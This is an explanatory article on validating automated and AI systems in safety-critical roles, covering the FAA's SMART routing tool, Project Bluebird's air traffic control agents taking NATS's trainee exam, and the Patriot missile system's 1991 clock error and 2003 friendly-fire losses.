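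Twenty-four House Democrats asked on 24 November for the data behind the expansion by 30 November. They wrote that they had received no substantive proof that the FAA had properly validated the system. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns about the pace. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

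Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines. He said the agency had expanded the tool because airlines and others wanted to try it on more routes, and had embedded a safety officer in the project. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that he named no benchmarks when asked which ones would show that SMART was ready to expand. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, said that if SMART left controllers' work unchanged, aviation unions should be confirming it, but he was hearing the opposite.

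Officials have said that testing, staff training and assessments came before the national expansion. That may well be true, but their statement is not an assurance case that others can examine. Federal policy classes AI in traffic control systems as high-impact, which requires testing before use, an impact assessment with independent review, and operator training. The October letter asked whether the department had classed SMART as high-impact and requested the signed safety risk document. A planning tool might fall outside that class, but the FAA would then need to explain why.

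### What a traffic manager can check

A traffic manager has far more time to decide than a pilot responding to a TCAS order. If SMART recommends a new route three hours before departure, the manager can look at the weather, see whether the route crosses closed airspace and call the centres along the way, and an airline dispatcher can check the fuel. These checks should catch recommendations that are plainly wrong.

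The manager cannot redo the forecast, because nobody can weigh 200 data streams by hand, and much of what the manager sees may come from the same data. According to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the tool is meant to give everyone "a single shared real-time picture". A shared picture prevents misunderstandings between airlines and controllers. But if a weather feed is wrong, both the recommendation and the screen used to check it could be wrong, which is another common-mode failure.

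At the hearing, Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights to Reagan National to divert. He thought SMART's forecast could have helped planners find routes around it. If so, SMART would have recommended routes that looked unnecessary on the managers' existing display, and a careful manager might have rejected them. SMART is most useful when its forecast includes information the manager doesn't have, but that is also when the manager is least able to check its recommendations.

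A single-number forecast also doesn't show how uncertain it is. Suppose a controller can safely handle 18 aircraft at once in a block of airspace, and SMART predicts a peak of 14 and recommends sending three more flights through it, making 17. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two aircraft, the extra flights raise the chance of exceeding the limit from about 2% to about 31%. A manager who sees only "17 of 18" will probably accept the recommendation, so SMART should also display the 31% chance, which would give the manager a reason to ask for a smaller change.

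Reviewers also have less time for each recommendation as SMART is used more. With fewer than four reroutes a day, they could spend an hour on each. American controllers handle roughly 45,000 flights a day. If SMART recommended changes to 2% of them, reviewers would get 900 recommendations a day, and a storm might bring 300 of those within three hours. At five minutes each, those 300 would keep more than eight people busy for the full three hours. With fewer reviewers, the FAA could still keep its promise that a person reviews every recommendation, but each review would be shorter.

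Under EASA's test, a tool can avoid qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. The reviews the FAA describes probably meet that standard for closed airspace and fuel, but not for the forecasts, which therefore need separate evidence. The forecasts are easy to score because the FAA can see within hours where the storm went and how many aircraft entered each block of airspace. It could publish how often SMART's forecasts were wrong, by how much and in what weather, alongside the same figures for the system SMART is replacing. It could also run SMART in new regions and score its forecasts before anyone acts on them.

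## Project Bluebird: AI agents take the trainee controllers' test

SMART advises traffic managers hours before a flight leaves. Project Bluebird is research into automating the controller's job, which is to tell aircraft to turn, climb or descend a few minutes before they would come too close to each other. NATS runs it with the University of Exeter and The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, more than 40 specialists work on it. Their programs, called agents, have so far given instructions only to simulated aircraft.

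In 2025 the team gave two agents the simulator exams that NATS uses for its trainee controllers. Both failed in January. One did much better in August but failed again because of safety.

### A simulation that allows for uncertainty

The agents work in a "digital twin", a simulation that reproduces the London Area Control Centre's airspace from NATS's records. It draws on more than 20 million flights since 2016, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026). A researcher hands one or more of the centre's 32 sectors to an agent. Aircraft elsewhere repeat their recorded flights, and the simulation takes over an aircraft's motion when the aircraft enters a sector the agent controls. The agent can issue 11 kinds of instruction, such as a heading, a level or a speed, and a simulated pilot carries each one out after a delay. The agent sees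 a wind forecast but not the actual wind that moves the aircraft.

Controllers don't know exactly how fast an aircraft will climb or descend, because they don't know its weight or how the crew will fly it. The usual model, EUROCONTROL's Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), ignores this and gives one answer for each aircraft type. Leaving out a temperature correction, its central equation is

rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × airspeed ÷ weight × energy share,

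where the energy share is the part of the spare power that goes into gaining height instead of speed. A negative result is a descent.

Bluebird keeps this equation but learns some of its inputs from past flights. For a descent, it replaces BADA's drag and speed with curves that vary with height. Each curve is an average plus a weighted sum of a few standard shapes. The program fits a bell-shaped distribution to the weights found in real descents by that aircraft type. It then draws a random set of weights from this distribution and solves the equation to produce one plausible descent. Repeating this a few hundred times shows the range of descents to expect. The equation prevents the program from generating a descent that no aircraft could fly.

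The program can also use the average curves alone to make a single best prediction. Pepper and colleagues compared such predictions with a week of real descents by Boeing 737-800s:

| Average error | Bluebird | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (knots) | 16.8 | 23.0 |
| Rate of descent (feet per minute) | 566 | 1,009 |

This is a large improvement, but the test may slightly overstate the model's accuracy. The test week began on 1 July 2019, and *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) gives the training period as July to September 2019, so some of the same flights may have been used to train the model. The remaining error also matters to a controller. After two minutes, an aircraft descending 566 feet per minute faster than predicted would be more than 1,100 feet below its expected height, which is more than the vertical separation minimum.

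### Hawk and Falcon

Hawk is a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that the developers wrote after long interviews with controllers and instructors. It first applies its main rules, which deal with conflicts, and then a second set meant to shorten each aircraft's route and get it to its cruising level sooner. Hawk chooses one instruction at a time and does not plan further ahead.

Falcon plans each aircraft's whole path through the sector as a list of waypoints and levels. It improves the plans with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES, which generates a batch of random variations, scores them, and generates the next batch around the best ones. Neither agent is a neural network. The project also has agents that learn by trial and error, but only these two took the exam.

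An example with invented numbers shows how their methods differ. Two aircraft are 64 nautical miles apart, flying straight towards each other at 480 knots each. One must climb from 28,000 to 36,000 feet and the other must descend from 36,000 to 28,000. If both start now and change height at 1,000 feet per minute, they will meet in four minutes at 32,000 feet.

Hawk might proceed as follows:

1. It projects both paths and finds the conflict.
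2. It applies a rule for opposite-direction traffic and turns each aircraft 10 degrees to its right. They will now pass 64 × sin 10° ≈ 11 miles apart.
3. It clears one to climb and the other to descend.
4. After they have passed, the second set of rules sends each aircraft straight to its exit point.

Falcon would start with the most efficient plan for each aircraft, a straight line with an immediate change of level. These plans conflict, so it would vary both together, moving waypoints sideways and making level changes earlier or later. If its score requires only the legal 5 miles plus a small margin, it might choose a waypoint halfway along each route, 2.6 miles to the right, so that the aircraft pass 5.2 miles apart. Each would fly about 0.2 miles further than in a straight line, compared with one mile under Hawk's solution.

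That saving amounts to about six seconds of flying, and it makes the plan vulnerable to errors in the wind forecast. If the forecast missed a 30-knot wind along the route, one aircraft would cover the ground at 450 knots and the other at 510. They would pass each other two miles from the planned place, only 4.9 miles apart. Hawk's headings would still keep them 11 miles apart, because the wind pushes both aircraft equally.

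### Three half-hours in Medway

Trainees at NATS spend five months on a course called Area Basic before more advanced training. They practise on about 30 simulator exercises in Medway, a fictional sector. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the course for software as Machine Basic Training. They started from the 39 objectives that the course tests in practical exercises, each traceable to legal requirements for controller training. In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors helped them decide which behaviour an agent had to show.

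Developers could run the practice exercises as often as they liked, but the exam exercises stayed hidden. Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exam exercises while an instructor watched. The instructor graded each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and wrote down the reasons. A separate assessor then read all the reports and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and a small isolated error rarely fails a candidate, but a repeated one may.

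The exam was fair only if the simulation preserved the conflicts the college had designed. The team therefore replayed trainees' recorded instructions and compared the simulated flights with the originals. In the three exam exercises, between 92% and 100% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 miles sideways and 500 feet vertically of the original flights, the limits instructors had suggested. People checked the others by hand.

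The assessor's judgments were:

| Agent and exam | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory |

Coordination means handing aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and level. Falcon did this perfectly because its developers required it of every plan. In January three of Hawk's aircraft missed their exit levels, one by enough to involve two other sectors. The assessor also found that Hawk's plans did not always account for the wider traffic. The developers changed Hawk's rules to find conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left at the right level.

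Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, blamed part of the January result on limited computing power. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, he said the team had made one agent, which he did not name, look less far ahead so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and that this hurt its long-term planning.

Hawk's improvement shows how useful written criticism is to developers. It is weaker evidence of general skill, because the developers had worked from the January reports. If the August exam reused the same three exercises, the developers already knew something about them. Keane and colleagues count 12 versions of the trainee assessment, so a later exam could use new ones.

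### Safe without another word

The safety grades reflect errors the assessors found, although the reports record no loss of separation by either agent. Falcon's assessor found several situations in which it had not ensured safety. Hawk's assessor found one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation in 90 minutes, or about one error every 13 minutes. Carvell and colleagues do not say in which round these errors occurred.

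The assessors wanted a fail-safe technique that the college teaches from the start. After every instruction, the aircraft should remain separated even if the controller never speaks again. Suppose an aircraft at 30,000 feet wants to climb to 36,000, and in three minutes it will cross the path of another aircraft at 34,000 feet. If it climbs at 2,000 feet per minute, it will reach 35,000 feet in two and a half minutes and cross safely above. A controller who trusted that prediction could clear it straight to 36,000 feet. But if it climbs at only 1,200 feet per minute, it will be at 33,600 feet when the paths cross, 400 feet below the other aircraft. The fail-safe instruction is to climb to 33,000 feet and wait. If the radio then fails, the aircraft levels off 1,000 feet below the other one.

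The prediction would usually be right, so an agent that relied on it could finish many exercises without a loss of separation, and only someone who looked at its technique would notice the risk. This is easier in the exam than it would be in real traffic, because aircraft in the college's exercises follow fixed performance rules and lack the random variation that the project built into its model of London.

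A strong argument for using human examiners is that they can learn much more from a short test than whether aircraft lost separation. By the calculation for failure-free hours, 90 minutes without a loss of separation shows, at 95% confidence, only that the agent causes fewer than about two an hour. In the same 90 minutes, an instructor may see the agent rely on a prediction when it clears one aircraft to climb towards another.

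A pass, however, would mean less for an agent than for a trainee. Instructors have seen many trainees and know roughly how someone who handles three exercises well will handle a fourth. They have no such experience with agents, and a program can handle three exercises correctly and then meet a combination its rules do not cover, as the British flight-plan software did after 15 million plans. Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade, which is true if one counts competencies, but the one it lacks is safety. The course is also only the first stage of a controller's training.

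Developers can build part of the examiner's test into the software. Keane and colleagues describe a measure of whether separation would last without further instructions, allowing for wide errors in the prediction. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) goes further with an agent called Mallard, which simulates each plan before issuing any instruction. It tries different winds and slow pilots, and also assumes 15 minutes without contact with the aircraft. If separation fails in any simulation, Mallard looks for another plan. But it is designed for future airspace in which aircraft follow fixed GPS lanes, and it has so far been tested in simplified traffic and has not yet taken the exam.

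### Do the markers agree?

The exam depends on instructors' judgment, so its results are reliable only if instructors mark consistently. Carvell and colleagues collected 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors mark each one independently. They measured how similarly the instructors ranked the runs. The average correlation between instructors (Spearman's rho) was 0.59, and agreement across the whole group (Kendall's W) was 0.64. Both equal 1 when everyone gives the same ranking. If seven markers scored at random, rho would be about 0 and W about 0.14.

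To test whether chance could explain the agreement, the team shuffled the scores many times and recalculated both figures. The shuffled scores agreed much less than the real ones. The instructors were also about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees, although the agents' unfamiliar style might have led them to disagree.

The two statistics are really one result, because for m markers they are linked by

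average rho = (m × W − 1) ÷ (m − 1).

With seven markers and W = 0.64, this gives 0.58, almost exactly the reported 0.59. Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, but "moderate" seems a better word. That is enough agreement to show that the marks mean something, but two instructors could still differ over a particular run. The figures also measure agreement on how the runs rank, so instructors could agree on which run was better and disagree about whether either was good enough. The written reasons and the separate assessor are therefore an important part of the exam.

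### Reading the agents' plans

If such an agent ever advises a controller, the controller will have to judge its proposals quickly. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) published preliminary findings on this in November, in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*. Controllers watched Hawk and Falcon handle simulated traffic and commented aloud. For each aircraft, the display circled the other aircraft that had influenced the agent's decision, and a list showed the agent's recent instructions. Falcon's display also drew its planned routes.

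The circles helped controllers diagnose mistakes. In one case, Hawk had treated an aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it. The controllers pointed out that the speed difference was 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing". At that rate, closing a gap of 5 miles would take 25 minutes. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk kept an aircraft on an assigned heading instead of letting it resume its own navigation.

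Controllers found Hawk easier to follow than Falcon. Falcon showed more of its plan, but plans for many aircraft at once were "a lot to interpret". But Hawk has no plan beyond its next instruction, so controllers inferred one from its past instructions. They may be surprised when Hawk does something that doesn't fit the plan they inferred.

Understanding an agent did not make the controllers trust it. They often judged its work to be below professional standards, and repeated mistakes made them more negative. A good display should have this effect when an agent performs badly. The study is small and early, and it does not report the number of participants. The controllers were commenting on an agent rather than relying on one while responsible for traffic, so the study does not show whether they would catch its mistakes in that position.

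Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), by a researcher on the project, tells of a controller who recalled being nervous when short-term conflict alert arrived, but who learned from experience the few situations in which it was wrong. Controllers could come to trust an agent in the same way, but every substantial change to its rules or training would make some of their experience out of date.

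### An unfinished assurance case

Keane and colleagues have begun an assurance case for the simulation. Its central claim is that the simulation is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses, mainly training and testing agents. Four lines of argument support this claim, covering the data, the virtual airspace, the prediction of aircraft paths and the connection to the agents.

One claim is that the simulation reproduces the variety of real descents by Boeing 737-800s. The evidence compares how long simulated and real aircraft take to descend. The share of aircraft that have finished descending by any given time differs between the two groups by at most about 16 percentage points. Turning one set of times into the other would require shifting them by about 32 seconds on average.

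Keane and colleagues set no limit beyond which such differences would count as failure, and for now they rely partly on whether the curves look alike. That is reasonable in early research, but without a limit no result could refute their claim, so it does not yet support much. They are stricter about GPT-5, a language model that creates traffic scenarios for training agents. They require it to meet every basic specification in their tests, and it did once they let it correct its errors.

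The researchers do not yet claim to have assured the simulation, and say the case sets out the evidence they still need. The case also concerns accuracy, not safety. It is unclear whether the simulation and an agent can be assured separately, because an agent may learn to exploit an error in the simulation that looks harmless by itself.

### What the exam leaves out

Agents send their instructions as data, so the exam does not test radio speech. A controller must speak to one aircraft at a time and check that each pilot repeats the instruction correctly, whereas an agent can instruct several aircraft at once. At Überlingen the controller never heard the Boeing's report of its TCAS descent, and a missed radio call like that cannot happen in this exam. The exam also leaves out human factors, which for trainees include how they recover from their own mistakes. Agreements with neighbouring sectors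 are fixed in advance, and the researchers can switch off the wind if an agent cannot handle it.

The simulation covers civil traffic above 19,500 feet and excludes military and police aircraft except where they affect civil flights. It simplifies the busier airspace around London's airports and does not support holding patterns. Researchers must set up emergencies, such as a radio failure, by hand.

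NATS originally described the project as an effort to build the first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials, alongside controllers. The plan later became a "shadow trial", which Karp and Iannotta described in the magazine *Aerospace America*. Live data would flow one way out of the control centre at Swanwick, and an agent would instruct simulated copies of the aircraft while human controllers handled the real ones. The researchers would then compare how the agent and the controllers handled the traffic. In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled the sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while controllers handled the one above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising".

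The team planned the live trial for 2026, but no published result shows that it has taken place. Keane and colleagues reported that the project had gained access to live data and was still developing the software to use it. The August article in Stuff does not mention a trial, and the November study used simulated exercises.

A shadow trial would show whether an agent can keep up with real traffic and imperfect data, without putting anyone at risk. It would be less conclusive about the agent's decisions, because once the agent turns an aircraft that the real controller left alone, the simulated aircraft no longer matches the real one's position. From then on, the researchers again depend on the simulation's predictions to know whether the aircraft would have stayed apart.

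## The Patriot system: the 1991 clock error and the 2003 friendly-fire losses

Unlike Project Bluebird's agents, Patriot's software has controlled real weapons. Crews first let it decide when to fire during the Gulf War of 1991.

On 25 February 1991, a rounding error kept a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, from detecting an Iraqi Scud missile. The battery did not fire, and the missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. These false alarms are harder to explain than the Dhahran failure because so many things went wrong at once.

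### How Patriot classifies a track

A battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a control van. In the van, an assistant helps the tactical control officer to identify tracks, and also fires the missiles. About six batteries make up a battalion, whose command post coordinates them.

The computer compares the height, speed and direction of each track with stored descriptions of several kinds of threat. A ballistic missile such as the Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound, and the computer can extend its path to a likely point of impact. An anti-radiation missile homes on a radar's own transmissions, so it heads for the battery. The computer also factors in whether the object answers an IFF query.

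An aircraft can fit one of these descriptions by accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computer labels a track an anti-radiation missile if it is faster than 400 knots, is descending, is heading within 10 degrees of the radar and does not answer IFF. A jet returning at 450 knots to an airfield behind the battery meets the first three conditions as soon as it starts its descent. The computer will then label it a missile unless its transponder answers. If the jet levels off or turns 15 degrees, it no longer meets all the conditions. Raising the minimum speed to 900 knots would exclude the jet, but also any slower anti-radiation missile.

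Patriot's crew must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode but not in automatic mode. They can abort a missile in flight in either mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, thinks so much automation suited Safeguard because people would accept a very high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where mistakes are more likely. His main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement.

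When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. That advice changed when the Army began using Patriot against ballistic missiles, which leave crews too little time to carry out each step themselves.

Sources disagree about how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to engage the Tornado in 2003. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, gives about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds for the same incident, in a passage about ballistic missiles. The inquiry had American witness statements and shared information with the US investigators, so its figure seems more reliable, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. Even a minute is very little time if the crew has to ask somebody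 else over a relayed radio link.

### A tenth of a second in binary

Patriot's designers expected it to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe and operate for only a few hours in one place, so that the enemy could not find it. But in Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in place to guard airfields and ports, and crews left them running. Alpha Battery at Dhahran had been on for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived.

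GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the congressional audit office, traces the failure to the computer's clock. After the radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer works out where the object should be at the next look:

predicted position = last position + velocity × time since the last detection.

The Patriot's computer processes radar signals only from a small region around the target's predicted position, called the range gate. An object inside the gate confirms that the track is a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer discards the signal from the real missile.

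The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so after an hour it read 36,000. To use this in the formula, the computer had to convert it into seconds by multiplying by one tenth. But a tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimal. It is

0.0001100110011001100110011…

and the pattern never ends. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had only 24 bits. GAO's figures fit a value cut off after 23 binary places, presumably because the other bit held the sign:

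209,715 ÷ 2,097,152 = 0.0999999046…

This is too small by about 0.0000000954. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million tenths of a second, so by then the calculated time was wrong by

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

GAO's table shows how far this moved the range gate:

| Hours running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
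| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile moving at 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours, when the shift was 137 metres. After 100 hours the shift was five times as large, far too great for tracking at either speed.

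The clock error would do no harm by itself, because if the computer subtracts one time from another and both are 0.34 seconds slow, the difference is still right to about one part in a million. The program must therefore have combined the inaccurate time with a more accurate one, although GAO does not say where. Short tests were unlikely to expose the fault, since the gate had moved only seven metres after an hour.

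### Two weeks of warning

Israeli crews discovered the problem because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had recorders too, but didn't use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly.

The dates below come from GAO, except 24 February, which comes from Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991).

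| February 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama receives Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours |
| 16 | The office releases corrected software |
| 21 | It warns users that very long run times could shift the range gate, and says new software is coming |
| 24 | A tape of the software arrives in Saudi Arabia |
| 25 | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26 | The software reaches Dhahran |

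The last few dates are consistent if the tape took two days to travel within Saudi Arabia. Army officials told GAO that the delay came from arranging air and ground transport in wartime. Installing the software would also have required shutting down the battery for at least one to two hours.

But the crew could have limited the clock error without the tape by switching Patriot off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Three restarts a day would have kept the shift to about 55 metres and left less than five minutes a day without cover. Bertuccelli gives a flight time of six to seven minutes for the Al Hussein, Iraq's longer-range version of the Scud, so a crew that received a prompt launch warning might have had time to restart before the missile arrived.

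Nobody told the crews to restart Patriot every eight hours. Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users did not run the system for eight hours or more at a time. They also did not use the Israeli data to work out when Patriot would stop tracking, although the calculation is easy. If the range gate shifts 20% in eight hours, it reaches the 50% shift at which tracking fails in 20 hours. The message of 21 February did not define "very long". Alpha Battery must have begun its final run at about the time of that message, so adding one sentence with the eight-hour instruction could have prevented the failure.

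The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that no Patriot fired at the Scud, which also wounded 97 people. The battery was operating outside the conditions its designers had assumed, and the people who understood the fault did not know this. The Army later ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems.

### The Tornado

In 2003 Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but its crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

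At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query, received no answer and fired. Their missile killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

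The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were much too broad. The Tornado's normal descent met these criteria, which covered the many types of missile available worldwide when they should have covered only those that Iraq was known to have.

A working IFF transponder would still have prevented the launch. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF (Mode 4) before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches during the flight. However, the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. It considered a power failure the most likely cause, since some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. Crews had a procedure for returning with a broken IFF, but this crew could not use it without knowing that theirs was broken.

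The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, but that is less convincing, because a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have prevented Mode 1 replies too.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so they had little idea what else was flying nearby. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

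Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change and the computer would then have reclassified it. ACAS X sometimes delays an alert because a few more seconds may show that it isn't needed. Under Patriot's firing doctrine, crews were to engage early, which is sensible against a real missile but leaves less time to discover that the target is something else.

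Investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but judged the rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

### An F-16 fires back

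On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The crew who shot down the Tornado had feared this kind of attack from the enemy.

Other pilots had begun to treat Patriot as a threat. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth's account of crews who found a Patriot radar locked on to them. The crews manoeuvred hard, released chaff (material that confuses radar) and called the AWACS radar aircraft to get the battery to stop. Such manoeuvres are also dangerous, because an aircraft dodging a friendly radar may leave the route that identifies it as friendly.

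Some tracks on Patriot displays also corresponded to no real object. Robert Riggs, a reporter travelling with a battery, compared it to "a bad science fiction movie in which the computer starts creating false targets", in an account held by the AI Incident Database. IFF does not help with a false track because there is no transponder to answer the query, and the lack of a reply makes the track look more hostile.

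### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted each target checked a second time before Patriot could fire. Crews left the computer in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone switched a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, near Karbala, this arrangement failed. Hawley's 2017 account gives the following sequence:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track.
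2. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the crews to prepare, not to fire.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
4. Near the expected target, the interceptor switched on its own seeker. It found no ballistic missile, but it did find an F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier.

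The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The director's order would only have prepared the launchers if the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, but they were in automatic mode, so it was in effect an order to fire. The director either didn't know which mode they were in or had forgotten.

Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs on important points. In that version, a battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, and the command post accepted the track as a missile. A second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded it was under attack. The reports reinforced each other, and the command post ordered two missiles launched.

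The right remedy depends on which account is correct. Narrower classification rules and better IFF might have helped if the computer had misread a real aircraft, but not if the original track was false. The court order *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (Stearns, 2008) refers to an Army conclusion that an "electromagnetic anomaly" had affected the battery, which supports Hawley's account of the interference. It remains unclear whether the command post meant to fire.

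Better links between units could have helped in either case. Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, later cited a naval commander's letter in court to argue that an AWACS radar plane had been correctly tracking the F/A-18 as friendly. But the military had not integrated Patriot with AWACS, so this information did not correct the Patriot operators' mistake.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its unclassified summary reports nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. It gives the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles as 4,000 to one, although those counts work out to about 4,600 to one.

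With so few enemies, even accurate software produces many false targets. Suppose it recognises every enemy missile and mistakes a friendly flight for a missile with probability e. Then the expected share of "missiles" on the display that are really friendly aircraft is

41,000e ÷ (41,000e + 9).

| Chance of mistaking a friendly flight | Expected false targets | Real missiles | Share of targets that are false |
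|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 4% |

In the second row, the software correctly identifies 99.9% of friendly flights, yet four out of five objects it identifies as missiles are friendly aircraft. The invented rates are per flight, but each flight could pass several batteries. The Board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. Over a million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce one false target on average.

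The odds may have been even worse for the Tornado. The Patriot crew's display labelled it an anti-radiation missile, but all nine enemy missiles in the Board's count were ballistic. If Iraq was firing no anti-radiation missiles, every such label was false, however rarely the software made the mistake.

The same arithmetic shows how the reports from two batteries could mislead people on 2 April. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a single report of a missile has an 82% chance of being false. A matching report from a second battery cuts that chance to about 0.5% if the second battery makes its errors independently and at the same rate. But if one source of interference affects both radars, or both computers misread the same flight path, the chance stays at 82%. The operators apparently treated the reports as independent, although both batteries used the same kind of equipment.

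In a 2007 study, Hawley counted 11 engagements by US units, of which two (18%) were against friendly aircraft. The Army understandably called this unacceptable. With only 11 cases, the percentage is a very rough estimate of Patriot's general reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%. It also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two losses would have been about 2% of engagements. Of the 41,000 flights, Patriot shot down two, or about one in 20,000.

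The Board judged Patriot "a substantial success" against missiles. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the Board considered the ninth a probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that, according to Central Command, crews did not fire at six more missiles because of where the missiles were expected to land.

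The missiles fired in 2003 were easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991 because they were slower and did not break up in flight. But their range was short, and the coalition wanted to intercept them high up in case they carried chemical weapons. The Board thought a heavy missile attack would require largely automatic operation. Such operation was poorly suited to 2003, when the crews faced a few missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

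### Crews who learned to trust the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how the Army had got into this position. He described the crew's problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the official inquiries, interviewed people at the base and watched crews train.

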